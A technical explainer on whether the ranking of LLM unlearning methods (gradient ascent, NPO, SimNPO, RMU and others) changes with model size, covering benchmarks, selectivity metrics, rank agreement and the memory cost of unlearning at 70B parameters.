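# How Language Model Size Changes Which Unlearning Methods Work Best

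## What would it mean for the best unlearning method to change with model size?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model, or the system around it, so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material. For language models, that material is usually private data that a person has a legal right to have deleted, copyrighted text, or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers published since 2021. Most of the reviewed papers that compare methods use models with one to eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

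A developer who must remove something from a model with 70 billion parameters (70B) therefore has to decide whether to trust a ranking of unlearning methods from much smaller models, since the best method at 1B may not be the best at 70B. In June 2026, Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang wrote in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* that they knew of no systematic study of how model size affects unlearning.

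The *forget set* is the material to remove, and the *retain set* holds the examples on which behaviour should stay the same. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes as its ideal a model retrained on the retain set alone. Such a model behaves correctly by definition, but repeating the whole training run is expensive for a large model. Researchers avoid this expense by using a small model. They fine-tune (train further) one copy on both sets and a second copy on the retain set only, then apply unlearning to the first copy and measure how close it comes to the second.

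No such second copy exists for knowledge that a model picked up from web text in its original training. Qiu and colleagues settle for a looser goal in that case, which is that the model should no longer hold the forget set but should keep everything else. The two goals can differ because a retrained model still guesses some answers correctly.

### What the methods do to a model

Most methods fine-tune the model on a sum of two losses. A loss is a number that training drives down, and here one loss falls as the model forgets while the other falls as it remembers:

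$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

The methods differ mainly in the first term. Below, $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the current model's probability of answer $y$ given prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the same probability in the original model, and $\mathbb{E}_f$ and $\mathbb{E}_r$ are averages over the forget and retain sets.

**Gradient ascent (GA)** is the simplest:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \mathbb{E}_f[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

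Gradient ascent flips the sign of the ordinary training gradient, so every step makes the forget-set answers less likely. It has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm has no lower limit. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, found a second problem: the gradient for each token (a word or piece of a word) is divided by that token's current probability, so the method pushes hardest on tokens the model has already forgotten. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. In their runs, general ability soon fell to zero, forgetting improved briefly and then got worse, and the model eventually wrote gibberish.

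**Gradient difference (GradDiff)** adds ordinary training on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_f[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)]$$

Its gradient lowers the probability of forget-set answers and raises the probability of retain-set answers in the same step. According to *SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, 2025), the report of an unlearning competition, how well this protects the model depends on the size of the retain set, and the protection may not extend to new examples.

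**Negative preference optimisation (NPO)** puts a floor under the loss:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

NPO's gradient is GA's multiplied by a weight, $2\pi_\theta^\beta/(\pi_\theta^\beta+\pi_0^\beta)$, which starts at 1 and shrinks towards 0 as the answer becomes less likely than it was in the original model. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simple classifier, that this slows the drift towards collapse exponentially. The weight shrinks more slowly when $\beta$ is smaller. When the answer is ten times less likely than at the start, the weight is about 0.18 with $\beta$ at 1, but 0.89 with $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) used in *MUSE*. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO turns into GA.

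**SimNPO** drops the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length $|y|$ instead. With its optional margin parameter at the usual value of zero, the loss is:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_f\left[\log\left(1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

Like NPO's gradient, SimNPO's is GA's times a shrinking weight, but the weight now depends only on the answer's length and current probability. Fan, Liu and colleagues designed SimNPO in *Simplicity Prevails* (2024) after noticing that NPO's weights are close to 1 for nearly all examples early in training, so NPO starts out behaving much like GA. The drawback, as *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) points out, is that no part of the forget loss now keeps the model near its original state. In that paper's tests, the model lost much of its general ability under SimNPO, even with a retain loss added.

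The fraction in NPO's loss suggests one way model size could reorder these methods. Fan and colleagues split a forget set by how well the original model had memorised each example. NPO gives less weight to the well-memorised examples, where $\pi_0$ is high, although those are the hardest to remove. If larger models memorise more of the forget set, NPO should do worse relative to SimNPO as models grow. That is an extrapolation from one model, and SimNPO's lack of an anchor could have the opposite effect.

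**Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU)** works on the model's internals. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Write $\phi_\theta(s)$ for the activations, the numbers that one chosen layer computes while the model reads a text $s$:

$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\lVert \phi_\theta(s) - c\,u\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $u$ is a fixed random vector and $c$ sets its length. The gradient pushes the activations on forget-set text towards that random direction, and a second term protects the activations on retain-set text. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) places the changes within a small window of layers, which someone has to choose. Wang and colleagues found RMU very sensitive to both the layer and $c$, and chose layer 9 and $c=4$ for one model and layer 21 and $c=2$ for another. "RMU at 70B" is therefore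 not fully defined until someone chooses the layers and $c$ for the 70B model.

Inference-time methods don't change the model's weights. Some change the input. A classifier detects prompts about the forbidden topic, and the system then blocks or corrupts them, or adds examples that steer the answer. Others change the output. Who's Harry Potter first trains a copy of the model further on the forget set, then lowers each next-word probability in proportion to how far the copy raised it. If the original gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the copy gives it 0.7, the system uses 0.5. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) uses the difference between two models' raw output scores, and its results were almost indistinguishable from retraining on the smallest forget set of the TOFU benchmark, described below. The objection to all these methods is that the information stays in the weights.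 Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) write in *TOFU* that unlearning through the prompt gives no real privacy in the sense of a right to be forgotten. Prompt filters still appeal to developers of very large models because they need no gradients from the model.

### Three benchmarks

TOFU contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors, and the task is to make a model forget 1%, 5% or 10% of those authors. Maini and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and the 1.3-billion-parameter Phi-1.5, both first fine-tuned on all 200 authors.

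MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books. Lee and colleagues used Llama-2-7B for the news half and ICLM-7B for the books half. Neither model had previously been trained on the texts in its half.

WMDP tests for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Its biology part has 1,273 questions, according to *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025). The questions cover knowledge that models pick up in their original training, so researchers can test an existing model without first fine-tuning it on the material.

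TOFU and MUSE both use ROUGE, which measures how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one. TOFU also reports two summary figures. *Forget quality* is the p-value from a statistical test of whether the unlearned model can be distinguished from the retrained one, and higher is better. *Model utility* is the harmonic mean of nine scores on the retained authors, real authors and general facts. It falls to zero if any one of those scores does.

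### Share forgotten, share retained, selectivity

Raw scores from models of different sizes are hard to compare, so it helps to express them as shares of where each model began. The share forgotten is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\text{forget-set score after unlearning}}{\text{forget-set score before}}$$

and the share retained is

$$R = \frac{\text{retain-set score after unlearning}}{\text{retain-set score before}}$$

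*Selectivity* is how far a method removes the target without harming the rest, defined here as $F + R - 1$. Suppose a small model scores 0.60 on both the forget set and the retain set, and unlearning lowers those scores to 0.15 and 0.45 respectively. Then $F$ and $R$ are both 0.75, and selectivity is 0.50. Selectivity is zero for a method that does nothing ($F=0$, $R=1$) and for one that wrecks the model completely ($F=1$, $R=0$).

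The following results come from applying the measure to the question-answering scores that Lee and colleagues published for MUSE. The "KL penalty" penalizes the model for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set.

| Method | News: F | News: R | News: selectivity | Books: F | Books: R | Books: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.11 | 0.63 |
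| Who's Harry Potter | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| GradDiff | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| GA | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 0.15 | 0.73 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Both the news and books halves of MUSE use 7B models, but they rank unlearning methods differently. Among the approximate methods, Who's Harry Potter ranks first on news and next to last on books, while NPO with retain-set training goes from last to first. Rankings can therefore change without any change in model size, so any claim that size reorders methods has to show larger differences than those between news and books.

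Retraining reaches a selectivity of only 0.48 on news, because the retrained model still gets partial credit on articles it never saw. The amount of partial credit varies from model to model. Before any fine-tuning on TOFU's invented authors, Llama-2-7B had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on questions about them and Phi-1.5 had 0.44; fine-tuning raised these to 0.98 and 0.87. A method that returned each model exactly to its starting point would therefore score an $F$ of 0.63 on the larger model and 0.49 on the smaller, which could be misread as the larger model forgetting better.

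The share retained is also less informative when a model scores near chance before unlearning. In the SemEval competition, the 1B model started close to random guessing on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its score could barely fall any further, and the organisers dropped their minimum-utility rule for that model.

### Higher utility is not the same as a smaller loss

Suppose a larger model starts at 0.80 on both sets, and the same method takes it to 0.20 on the forget set and 0.52 on the retain set. Its final utility of 0.52 is higher than the small model's 0.45, but it does worse on the other three measures. It lost 0.28 where the small model lost 0.15, its share retained is 0.65 against 0.75, and its selectivity is 0.40 against 0.50. A chart of final utility against size would therefore slope upwards even though the method works less well on the larger model.

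The same thing happens in published results. When Wang and colleagues used NPO to remove 10% of TOFU's authors, their retain-set score (a measure of how much of the right answers the model still holds) fell from 0.828 to 0.130 on Llama-2-7B and from 0.443 to 0.086 on Phi-1.5. The larger model ended with the higher score but kept a smaller share of its starting score, 16% compared with 19%. The forget-set scores fell by about the same proportions, which leaves selectivity near zero on both models. In other entries in the same results, the larger model kept the larger share. When GA removed 1% of the authors, for example, Llama-2-7B kept 52% and Phi-1.5 kept 25%. The two models also come from different families, so neither comparison isolates size.

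This distinction affects how to interpret the most relevant recent finding. Di Gennaro and colleagues ran two methods on Qwen2.5 models of several sizes and found that forgetting stayed roughly level while retain utility rose with size. They describe this as an improving trade-off, which is correct in absolute terms and is enough for a developer who only cares how good the final model is. But determining whether unlearning does proportionally less damage to larger models also requires each model's utility before unlearning.

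### Measuring whether two orders agree

Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. The rankings agree on a pair of methods if both put the same one ahead. Tau is the number of pairs on which they agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 (same order) to −1 (exactly reversed).

Di Gennaro and colleagues measured forgetting in two ways for TOFU on Llama-2-7B. The order from best to worst is GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, GA when the methods are ranked by how little the model's answers overlap with the true ones, and GA, GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO when they are ranked by how improbable the true answers have become. Of the six pairs of methods, the three without GA agree and the three with GA disagree, so tau is 0. Both rankings come from the same model, data and training runs, so the choice of metric alone moves GA from last place to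 first. Tau can therefore show an effect of model size only if the metric is the same at every size.

With so few methods, rankings also often agree by chance. Four methods can be ranked in 24 orders, so if all were equally likely, two rankings would match perfectly about 4% of the time. They would have a tau of 0.67 or more, meaning at most one pair is ordered differently, 17% of the time, and the same winner 25% of the time. These figures understate chance agreement, because GA tends so strongly to collapse that it is almost certain to rank last on utility at any size. The other three methods have only six possible orders, so their rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in six.

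Tau also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. In the first of those two rankings, NPO scored 0.366, SimNPO 0.349 and GA 0.330, with standard deviations across runs of up to 0.029. Rerunning the experiment could easily change the order of all three.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who writes that unlearning "works differently" on larger models may mean any of three things. Suppose three methods have selectivities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 on a 1B-parameter model.

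*The order changes.* At 70B the same methods, listed in the same sequence, score 0.35, 0.45 and 0.20. This is the only case in which small-model rankings are misleading. The method that scored best on the small model is now the wrong choice, so the developer has to run a new comparison at or near the target size.

*All methods improve or worsen together.* At 70B they score 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40. The developer should still pick the same method, but a forecast of its damage based on the 1B results would be wrong. A study that follows one method across sizes can detect this kind of shift in that method, but it provides no evidence about how the methods rank. A study of two methods provides little evidence about ranking, because only two orders are possible and the orders at two sizes would match half the time by chance.

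*The gaps shrink.* At 70B, the three methods score 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46. The ranking stays the same but hardly matters, so the developer can choose on cost or convenience. Gaps can shrink simply because the scores have a maximum, and methods that approach it must score close together. Small gaps can also make the order appear to change, because ordinary variation between runs is enough to swap methods that score within a few hundredths of each other. Telling a real reversal from noise takes repeated runs at each model size, with the spread reported next to the averages.

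## Why do most comparisons use models of one to eight billion parameters?

Few researchers have run comparisons of that kind on models larger than 8B, and this has been true since the field began. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Blanco-Justicia, Jebreel and colleagues, 2024) lists the models used in 14 early unlearning papers, which range from ALBERT, with 11 million parameters, to a version of Llama with 30 billion. Eight of the papers used a model above one billion parameters, and only one, by Belrose and colleagues, went above seven billion. That paper dealt with bias, so none of the 14 tried to remove facts or texts from a model larger than 7B.

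Typical sizes have risen since then, but the upper limit has hardly changed. In October 2025, Qiu and colleagues put the usual limit at 10 billion parameters and doubted whether the methods would carry over to larger models. Eight months later, Di Gennaro and colleagues still knew of no systematic study of model size. Most papers from the second half of 2026 use models in the same range. *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* (2026) uses models of 0.5B to 7B, *UnlearningSoup* (2026) uses models of 1B to 8B, and *ShadowBench* (2026) compares three methods on two 8B models. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) is an exception, testing eight methods on Qwen3-32B as well as on three models of 3B to 8B.

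### Benchmarks come with small models

Before researchers can test unlearning with TOFU, they need a model trained on the 200 invented authors. OpenUnlearning, a shared code library for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, supplies Llama 3 models of 1B, 3B and 8B that have already had this training. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) report in *OpenUnlearning* that an experiment on the 1B model takes about 15 minutes and 20 GB of memory on a GPU, the type of processor that trains these models. They ran their own ranking of eight methods on the 1B model alone. Later papers reuse the library's models. *Learning What to Forget* (2026), for example, takes its TOFU models from the 1B and 8B checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights). A researcher who wants to run TOFU at 70B has to fine-tune a 70B model on all the invented authors first.

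Some metrics then require a second 70B model, fine-tuned on the retain set only. These include TOFU's forget quality and privacy tests that check whether an attacker could tell that the forget set was in the training data, using this retrained model as the baseline. Leaving these metrics out saves a training run but can change which method ranks first. When Dorna and colleagues combined forgetting, privacy and utility into one score, SimNPO came first with 0.53 and GradDiff came last with 0.009. When they dropped privacy, GradDiff came first with 0.87. GradDiff forgets so aggressively that its behaviour no longer resembles a retrained model's, and only the privacy tests penalise that. If a 70B study without a retrained model ranked methods differently from a 1B study with one, the difference might come from the missing metrics rather than from model size.

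For some material, no suitable larger model exists. In *UCD*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025) ran MUSE on the larger Llama-2-13B but used only the news half, because a Llama 2 model without the Harry Potter books would have had to be trained from scratch. Qiu and colleagues add that outsiders usually cannot see a commercial model's training data and so could not build the retrained model even with enough computing power.

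The WMDP benchmark needs neither a fine-tuned model nor a retrained one, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* uses it for its 32B results.

### One comparison takes hundreds of runs

A single unlearning run on a 7B model is short. Di Gennaro and colleagues timed seven methods on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. GA and RMU each took about 5 minutes on TOFU, and NPO with a KL penalty took 16 minutes. That NPO variant was the slowest on MUSE's news articles, at 68 minutes.

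Comparing unlearning methods takes a lot of compute because each method must be run many times. Each has settings, such as the learning rate and the weight on the retain loss, and a poor choice can make a good method look bad. Dorna and colleagues therefore gave each of their eight methods 27 tuning trials, or 216 runs in all. At 15 minutes per run for a 1B model, that is 54 hours on one GPU.

Computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. In *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), RMU took about three times as long on Llama 3.2 3B as on Llama 3.2 1B. On that basis, 27 trials of NPO with a KL penalty on MUSE's news articles would take about 30 H100-hours at 7B and 300 at 70B. This estimate covers one method on one benchmark and excludes the repeated runs needed to tell whether a difference between methods is larger than the noise.

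Published totals tend to understate the computation these experiments require. *BLADE* (2026) reports about 450 GPU-hours for its experiments on six benchmarks, excluding failed attempts and searches over settings. *UnlearningSoup* limits computation by giving each existing method seven tuning iterations on TOFU.

Results at a large size are hard to interpret when researchers skip the search for suitable settings. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, RMU lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 0.698 to 0.329. On Qwen3-32B, which started at 0.815, RMU and six of the other seven methods raised the score slightly. Either these methods fail on the 32B model or the settings did not suit it, and finding out which takes many more runs at that size.

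Every trial also needs at least one evaluation. Most methods train for a fixed number of steps, so researchers often save several checkpoints and evaluate each one to find the best. A 70B checkpoint takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, so ten take up 1.4 TB. Di Gennaro and colleagues left checkpoint selection out of their timings. They designed their own method, MASC, to avoid it. MASC stops automatically once the model no longer scores the forget-set tokens much higher than the most likely alternatives, and it took about 90 seconds on TOFU.

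### Why 70 billion parameters overflow a large server

GA, NPO and RMU all need a model's weights. The developers of the strongest models keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot apply these methods to those models, even with a large budget. Anyone can download Llama-2-70B, however, so private weights don't explain why so few papers test 70B models. The main technical obstacle at that size is memory.

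Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. The standard optimiser, Adam, keeps two running averages for every parameter. Mixed-precision training, which does most of its arithmetic with 16-bit numbers to save time, usually keeps a more exact 32-bit copy of the weights as well. In bytes per parameter, the total is

$$\underbrace{2}_{\text{weights}}+\underbrace{2}_{\text{gradients}}+\underbrace{4}_{\text{32-bit copy}}+\underbrace{4+4}_{\text{Adam's averages}}=16$$

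A 1B model therefore needs about 16 GB, an 8B model 128 GB and a 70B model 1,120 GB, plus memory for the activations stored during training. The largest A100, an older Nvidia GPU, has 80 GB, which is consistent with Dorna and colleagues' remark that models of 8B and above often need several GPUs.

A server with eight H200s, newer Nvidia GPUs with 141 GB of memory each, has 1,128 GB in total. Gradient ascent on a 70B model takes 1,120 GB, which leaves 1 GB per GPU for the activations. NPO also compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which adds 140 GB and brings the total to 1,260 GB, more than the server has.

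Suriyakumar and colleagues tried these methods on Llama-2-70B with this hardware. Gradient ascent fit in memory, but NPO and GradDiff did not. GradDiff doesn't keep a frozen copy of the model, but it processes retain-set and forget-set examples together, and storing activations for both could easily use up the little memory left.

The memory estimates fit the reported failure at 70B well, but they do not prove that memory caused it. The same rule gives 208 GB for a 13B model, yet Suriyakumar and colleagues say existing methods need a minimum of two A100s at that size, which have at most 160 GB in total. TOFU's default optimiser can move Adam's averages to ordinary memory when the GPU is full, which may explain the difference. The failure at 70B is therefore evidence about only one set-up on one server. Suriyakumar and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by training only two smaller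 models and using their outputs to correct those of the 70B model, but all three models have to run whenever a user asks a question.

### Ways to fit a larger model

The frozen copy is the easiest part to remove. NPO's loss uses the original model only through $\pi_0(y|x)$, which is one number per forget-set example and never changes. TOFU's 10% forget set has 400 examples, so a researcher can run the original model once, save 400 numbers and unload it. NPO then needs about as much memory as gradient ascent. The KL penalty requires more storage because it uses the original model's probability for every word in the vocabulary at every position in the retain-set text, but these numbers can be stored on disk. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) describes another solution for 7B and 8B models on two 48 GB GPUs, which is to keep the frozen copy in CPU memory and move it to the GPUs only when the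 method needs it.

Training only some of the layers saves much more memory. Dorna and colleagues train only three layers in their RMU experiments. Three of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers hold about 2.6 billion parameters, and only those parameters need gradients, a 32-bit copy and Adam's averages. The total is about 177 GB, or 317 GB with a frozen copy of the original model. The measurements in *Spectral Unlearning* are consistent with this. Between the 1B and 3B models, RMU's running time tripled, but its memory use rose by only a quarter to a half.

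LoRA keeps all the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. Where a layer would normally multiply its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$, it now computes

$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. Training changes $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. For a matrix with 8,192 rows and columns and a rank of 16, that is about 262,000 instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) calls full fine-tuning of modern models prohibitively expensive and presents LoRA as an attractive alternative for this reason. Training 0.4% of the parameters of a 70B model takes about 144 GB of memory. With LoRA, NPO doesn't need a separate frozen copy, because switching off the added matrices gives back the original model.

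The following estimates for a 70B model leave out activations, so the real requirements are somewhat higher.

| Set-up at 70B | Memory (GB) | H200s needed |
|---|---|---|
| NPO, all weights, frozen copy on the GPUs | 1,260 | 9 |
| NPO, all weights, saved probabilities | 1,120 | 8 |
| GA, all weights | 1,120 | 8 |
| RMU, three layers, frozen copy on the GPUs | 317 | 3 |
| NPO with LoRA, rank 16 | 144 | 2 |

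A laboratory that wants to train all the weights can also spread the model over more machines with ZeRO-3, a technique that splits the weights, gradients and optimiser data among all the GPUs. With two eight-GPU servers, NPO's 1,260 GB comes to 79 GB per GPU, which leaves 62 GB on each for activations. OpenUnlearning already supports ZeRO-3, and it can also move data to ordinary memory or disks, which is slower but needs fewer GPUs. The methods themselves therefore don't prevent a comparison at 70B. Suriyakumar and colleagues had one server, which is more than most academic laboratories have, and they describe 7B models as the size those laboratories can manage.

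Memory-saving methods such as LoRA can complicate comparisons across model sizes. A researcher who compares LoRA at 70B with full fine-tuning at 7B has changed both model size and the type of update. Isolating the effect of size requires using the same type of update on every model, including small ones that would fit in memory without LoRA.

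## Does the order of methods hold between one and eight billion parameters?

The order partly holds. On the TOFU benchmark, about three in four pairs of methods keep the same order when the model grows from roughly 1B to 8B parameters. The methods near the top and bottom tend to stay there, and most changes in rank occur in the middle. Some of these changes have little to do with size, because papers that test the same methods on the same 1B model also rank them differently from one another.

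### From toy models to 6.9 billion parameters

The best case for trusting small models comes from *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* by Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2025). They built TinyMem, a set of toy models with 2 to 16 layers, because experiments on large models were slow. They trained the models on number sequences or Wikipedia text after altering a small share of the data. Some altered sequences contained random errors ("noise"), and others contained a trigger followed by one repeated token (a "backdoor"). A model that reproduces an altered sequence exactly must have memorised it.

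Sakarvadia and colleagues compared 17 ways to prevent or remove this memorisation. Three change the original training, three fine-tune the model afterwards, and eleven are unlearning methods, five of them new. The researchers conclude that methods developed on TinyMem also work on production-grade models.

The researchers tested only eight of the 17 methods on the larger models, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B. They left out three unlearning methods that needed too much time or memory, and all six training and fine-tuning methods, which had done worse on the toy models. The Pythia results therefore provide no evidence on whether unlearning still beats training and fine-tuning at larger sizes. Greedy, one of the eight methods tested, was so slow on these models that the researchers tried only one choice of settings for it.

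For each of the eight methods, the paper reports the percentage of sequences still memorised and the perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text. We can adapt selectivity to these numbers by dividing the perplexity before unlearning by the perplexity after and using the result as the share retained. The toy model in this table has four layers and was trained on Wikipedia text with noise.

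| Method | Toy model | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Subnet | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Activations | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Durable | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Subnet | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Slimming | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Hard Concrete | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Greedy | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Durable-aggregate | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.45 |

The top two methods are the same in all three columns. Balanced Subnet, which ranks first, finds and removes the weights a model needs to reproduce memorised text, except those that also matter for other text. The order of the other methods was less consistent. Kendall's tau is 0.57 between the toy model and Pythia 6.9B, and 0.86 between the two Pythia models. Slimming is the clearest example of a method that did not carry over. On the toy model it removed all the noise and raised perplexity by 9%, but on Pythia 6.9B it left 58% of the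 sequences memorised, down from 89%.

The toy results also depend on what the model has memorised. When the same Wikipedia model had learned backdoors, Balanced Subnet removed all of them, and each of the other seven methods left at least 93% of them in place. A researcher who tested only on backdoors would have rejected the Activations method, which came second on both Pythia models.

All eight methods in TinyMem delete weights or neurons, whereas GA, GradDiff, NPO and RMU train the model on a forget loss. TinyMem therefore provides no evidence about the order of those four.

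### Four standard methods on real facts

Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, tested those four methods on Llama 3 models of 1B, 3B and 8B. Their benchmark, UNLamb, has about 11,600 questions about facts in the Wikidata database. They ranked each question by views of its subject's Wikipedia page. In the main test, they used each method to remove either the most viewed 10% of facts ("popular") or the least viewed 10% ("rare"), about 1,160 questions each. The middle 80% formed the retain set.

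Borisiuk and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on every question and then unlearned with LoRA. They scored answers by their overlap with the correct ones. These are the shares forgotten and retained, and the selectivity, for popular facts:

| Method | 1B: F | 1B: R | 1B: selectivity | 3B: F | 3B: R | 3B: selectivity | 8B: F | 8B: R | 8B: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
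| NPO | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.37 | −0.28 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| GA | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| GradDiff | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| RMU | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.60 | −0.28 |

The 1B and 8B models rank the methods identically, so tau is 1. The 3B model gives the order GradDiff, GA, RMU, NPO, and its tau with either of the others is −0.33. Selectivity for rare facts follows the same pattern:

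| Method | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| NPO | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| GradDiff | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | −0.13 | −0.19 | −0.12 |

The 1B and 8B orders match again. At 3B, the first three methods are in reverse order, which gives a tau of 0 with each of the other two sizes.

If increasing model size gradually favoured some methods over others, the 3B order should fall between the 1B and 8B orders. It doesn't, which suggests that something other than size is responsible. NPO's result at 3B also looks odd. It lowered the forget-set score, which covers the popular facts it was supposed to remove, by a third, but lowered the retain-set score by almost two thirds. At 1B and 8B, it lowered the forget-set score more than the retain-set score. If NPO had lowered the 3B forget-set score to below 0.18 instead of to 0.535, it would have ranked second instead of last,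 and tau with the other sizes would have been 0.33 instead of −0.33.

The match between 1B and 8B is also fragile. Borisiuk and colleagues used one random seed, so there is no measure of how much the scores vary between runs. The 1B model also learned little from fine-tuning. It scored 0.456 on popular facts, 0.160 on rare facts and 0.129 on the retain set, while the 8B model scored at least 0.969 on all three. Because the 1B model's retain-set score started so low, a change of 0.01 in that score moves the share retained by 0.08. If NPO's retain-set score at 1B were 0.005 lower, its lead over GA for popular facts would disappear. Borisiuk and colleagues regard 8B as the smallest size at which their comparison is meaningful.

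### A different scoring rule picks a different winner

A developer may care less about selectivity than about keeping a minimum amount of knowledge. They might consider only methods that keep at least 80% of the retain-set score, then choose the one that makes the model forget the most.

| Rule | Facts | 1B winner | 3B winner | 8B winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest selectivity | Popular | NPO | GradDiff | NPO |
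| Highest selectivity | Rare | GA | GradDiff | GA |
| Most forgotten with R of at least 0.8 | Popular | GradDiff | GradDiff | NPO |
| Most forgotten with R of at least 0.8 | Rare | GradDiff | GradDiff | GA |

Both rules select the same methods at 8B. Results at 1B correctly predict both choices under the first rule but neither under the second, where GradDiff wins at 1B because no other method keeps 80% of the retain-set score. Using GradDiff on the 8B model would be a serious mistake for popular facts, since it lowered the model's score on them only from 1.000 to 0.998.

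The winner also depends on the cut-off. If the developer required 85% instead of 80%, NPO would no longer qualify for popular facts at 8B, where it kept 84%. GradDiff would then win at all three sizes, although it forgot almost nothing at 8B.

### The same reversal without any change in size

Borisiuk and colleagues also removed 15% of the facts from the 8B model at several learning rates. For popular facts, selectivity at the lowest rate was 0.35 for GA, 0.05 for NPO, and about zero for GradDiff and RMU, with GradDiff slightly above RMU. At three times that rate, GradDiff had the highest selectivity at 0.37, followed by NPO at 0.13, GA at 0 and RMU at −0.51. GA and GradDiff swapped first and third place while NPO stayed second, exactly as happened between the 1B and 3B models for rare facts.

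The weight on GradDiff's retain loss had a similar effect. In the main comparison, GradDiff had a selectivity of zero for popular facts at 8B. When Borisiuk and colleagues set the weight to 0.2, the forget-set score fell to 0.38 and the retain-set score to 0.78, for a selectivity of 0.41, almost level with NPO's 0.43. GradDiff's third place at 8B is therefore due more to one setting than to the method itself.

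The settings also complicate the paper's main conclusion that larger models have more trouble forgetting popular facts and that rare facts are easier to remove cleanly. GA did much more damage to the 8B model when removing popular facts, and the model kept 41% of its retain-set score, compared with 88% for rare facts. But the model also forgot 81% of the popular facts and only 35% of the rare ones, and GA's selectivity was 0.22 for both. NPO was more selective on popular facts (0.43) than on rare ones (0.16). At the same settings, both methods had a stronger effect on popular facts, which increased both forgetting and damage.

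### General ability after removing 10% of the facts

The three models began with MMLU scores of 43.5%, 60.1% and 67.0%. This table gives the percentage points each method cost them:

| Method | 1B: popular | 1B: rare | 3B: popular | 3B: rare | 8B: popular | 8B: rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| NPO | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
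| RMU | 8.3 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

The larger models lost less of their MMLU scores, even though they started with higher ones. MMLU has four options per question, so guessing gives a score of 25%. For popular facts, GA removed about a quarter of the 1B model's score above that level, but less than 3% of the 8B model's.

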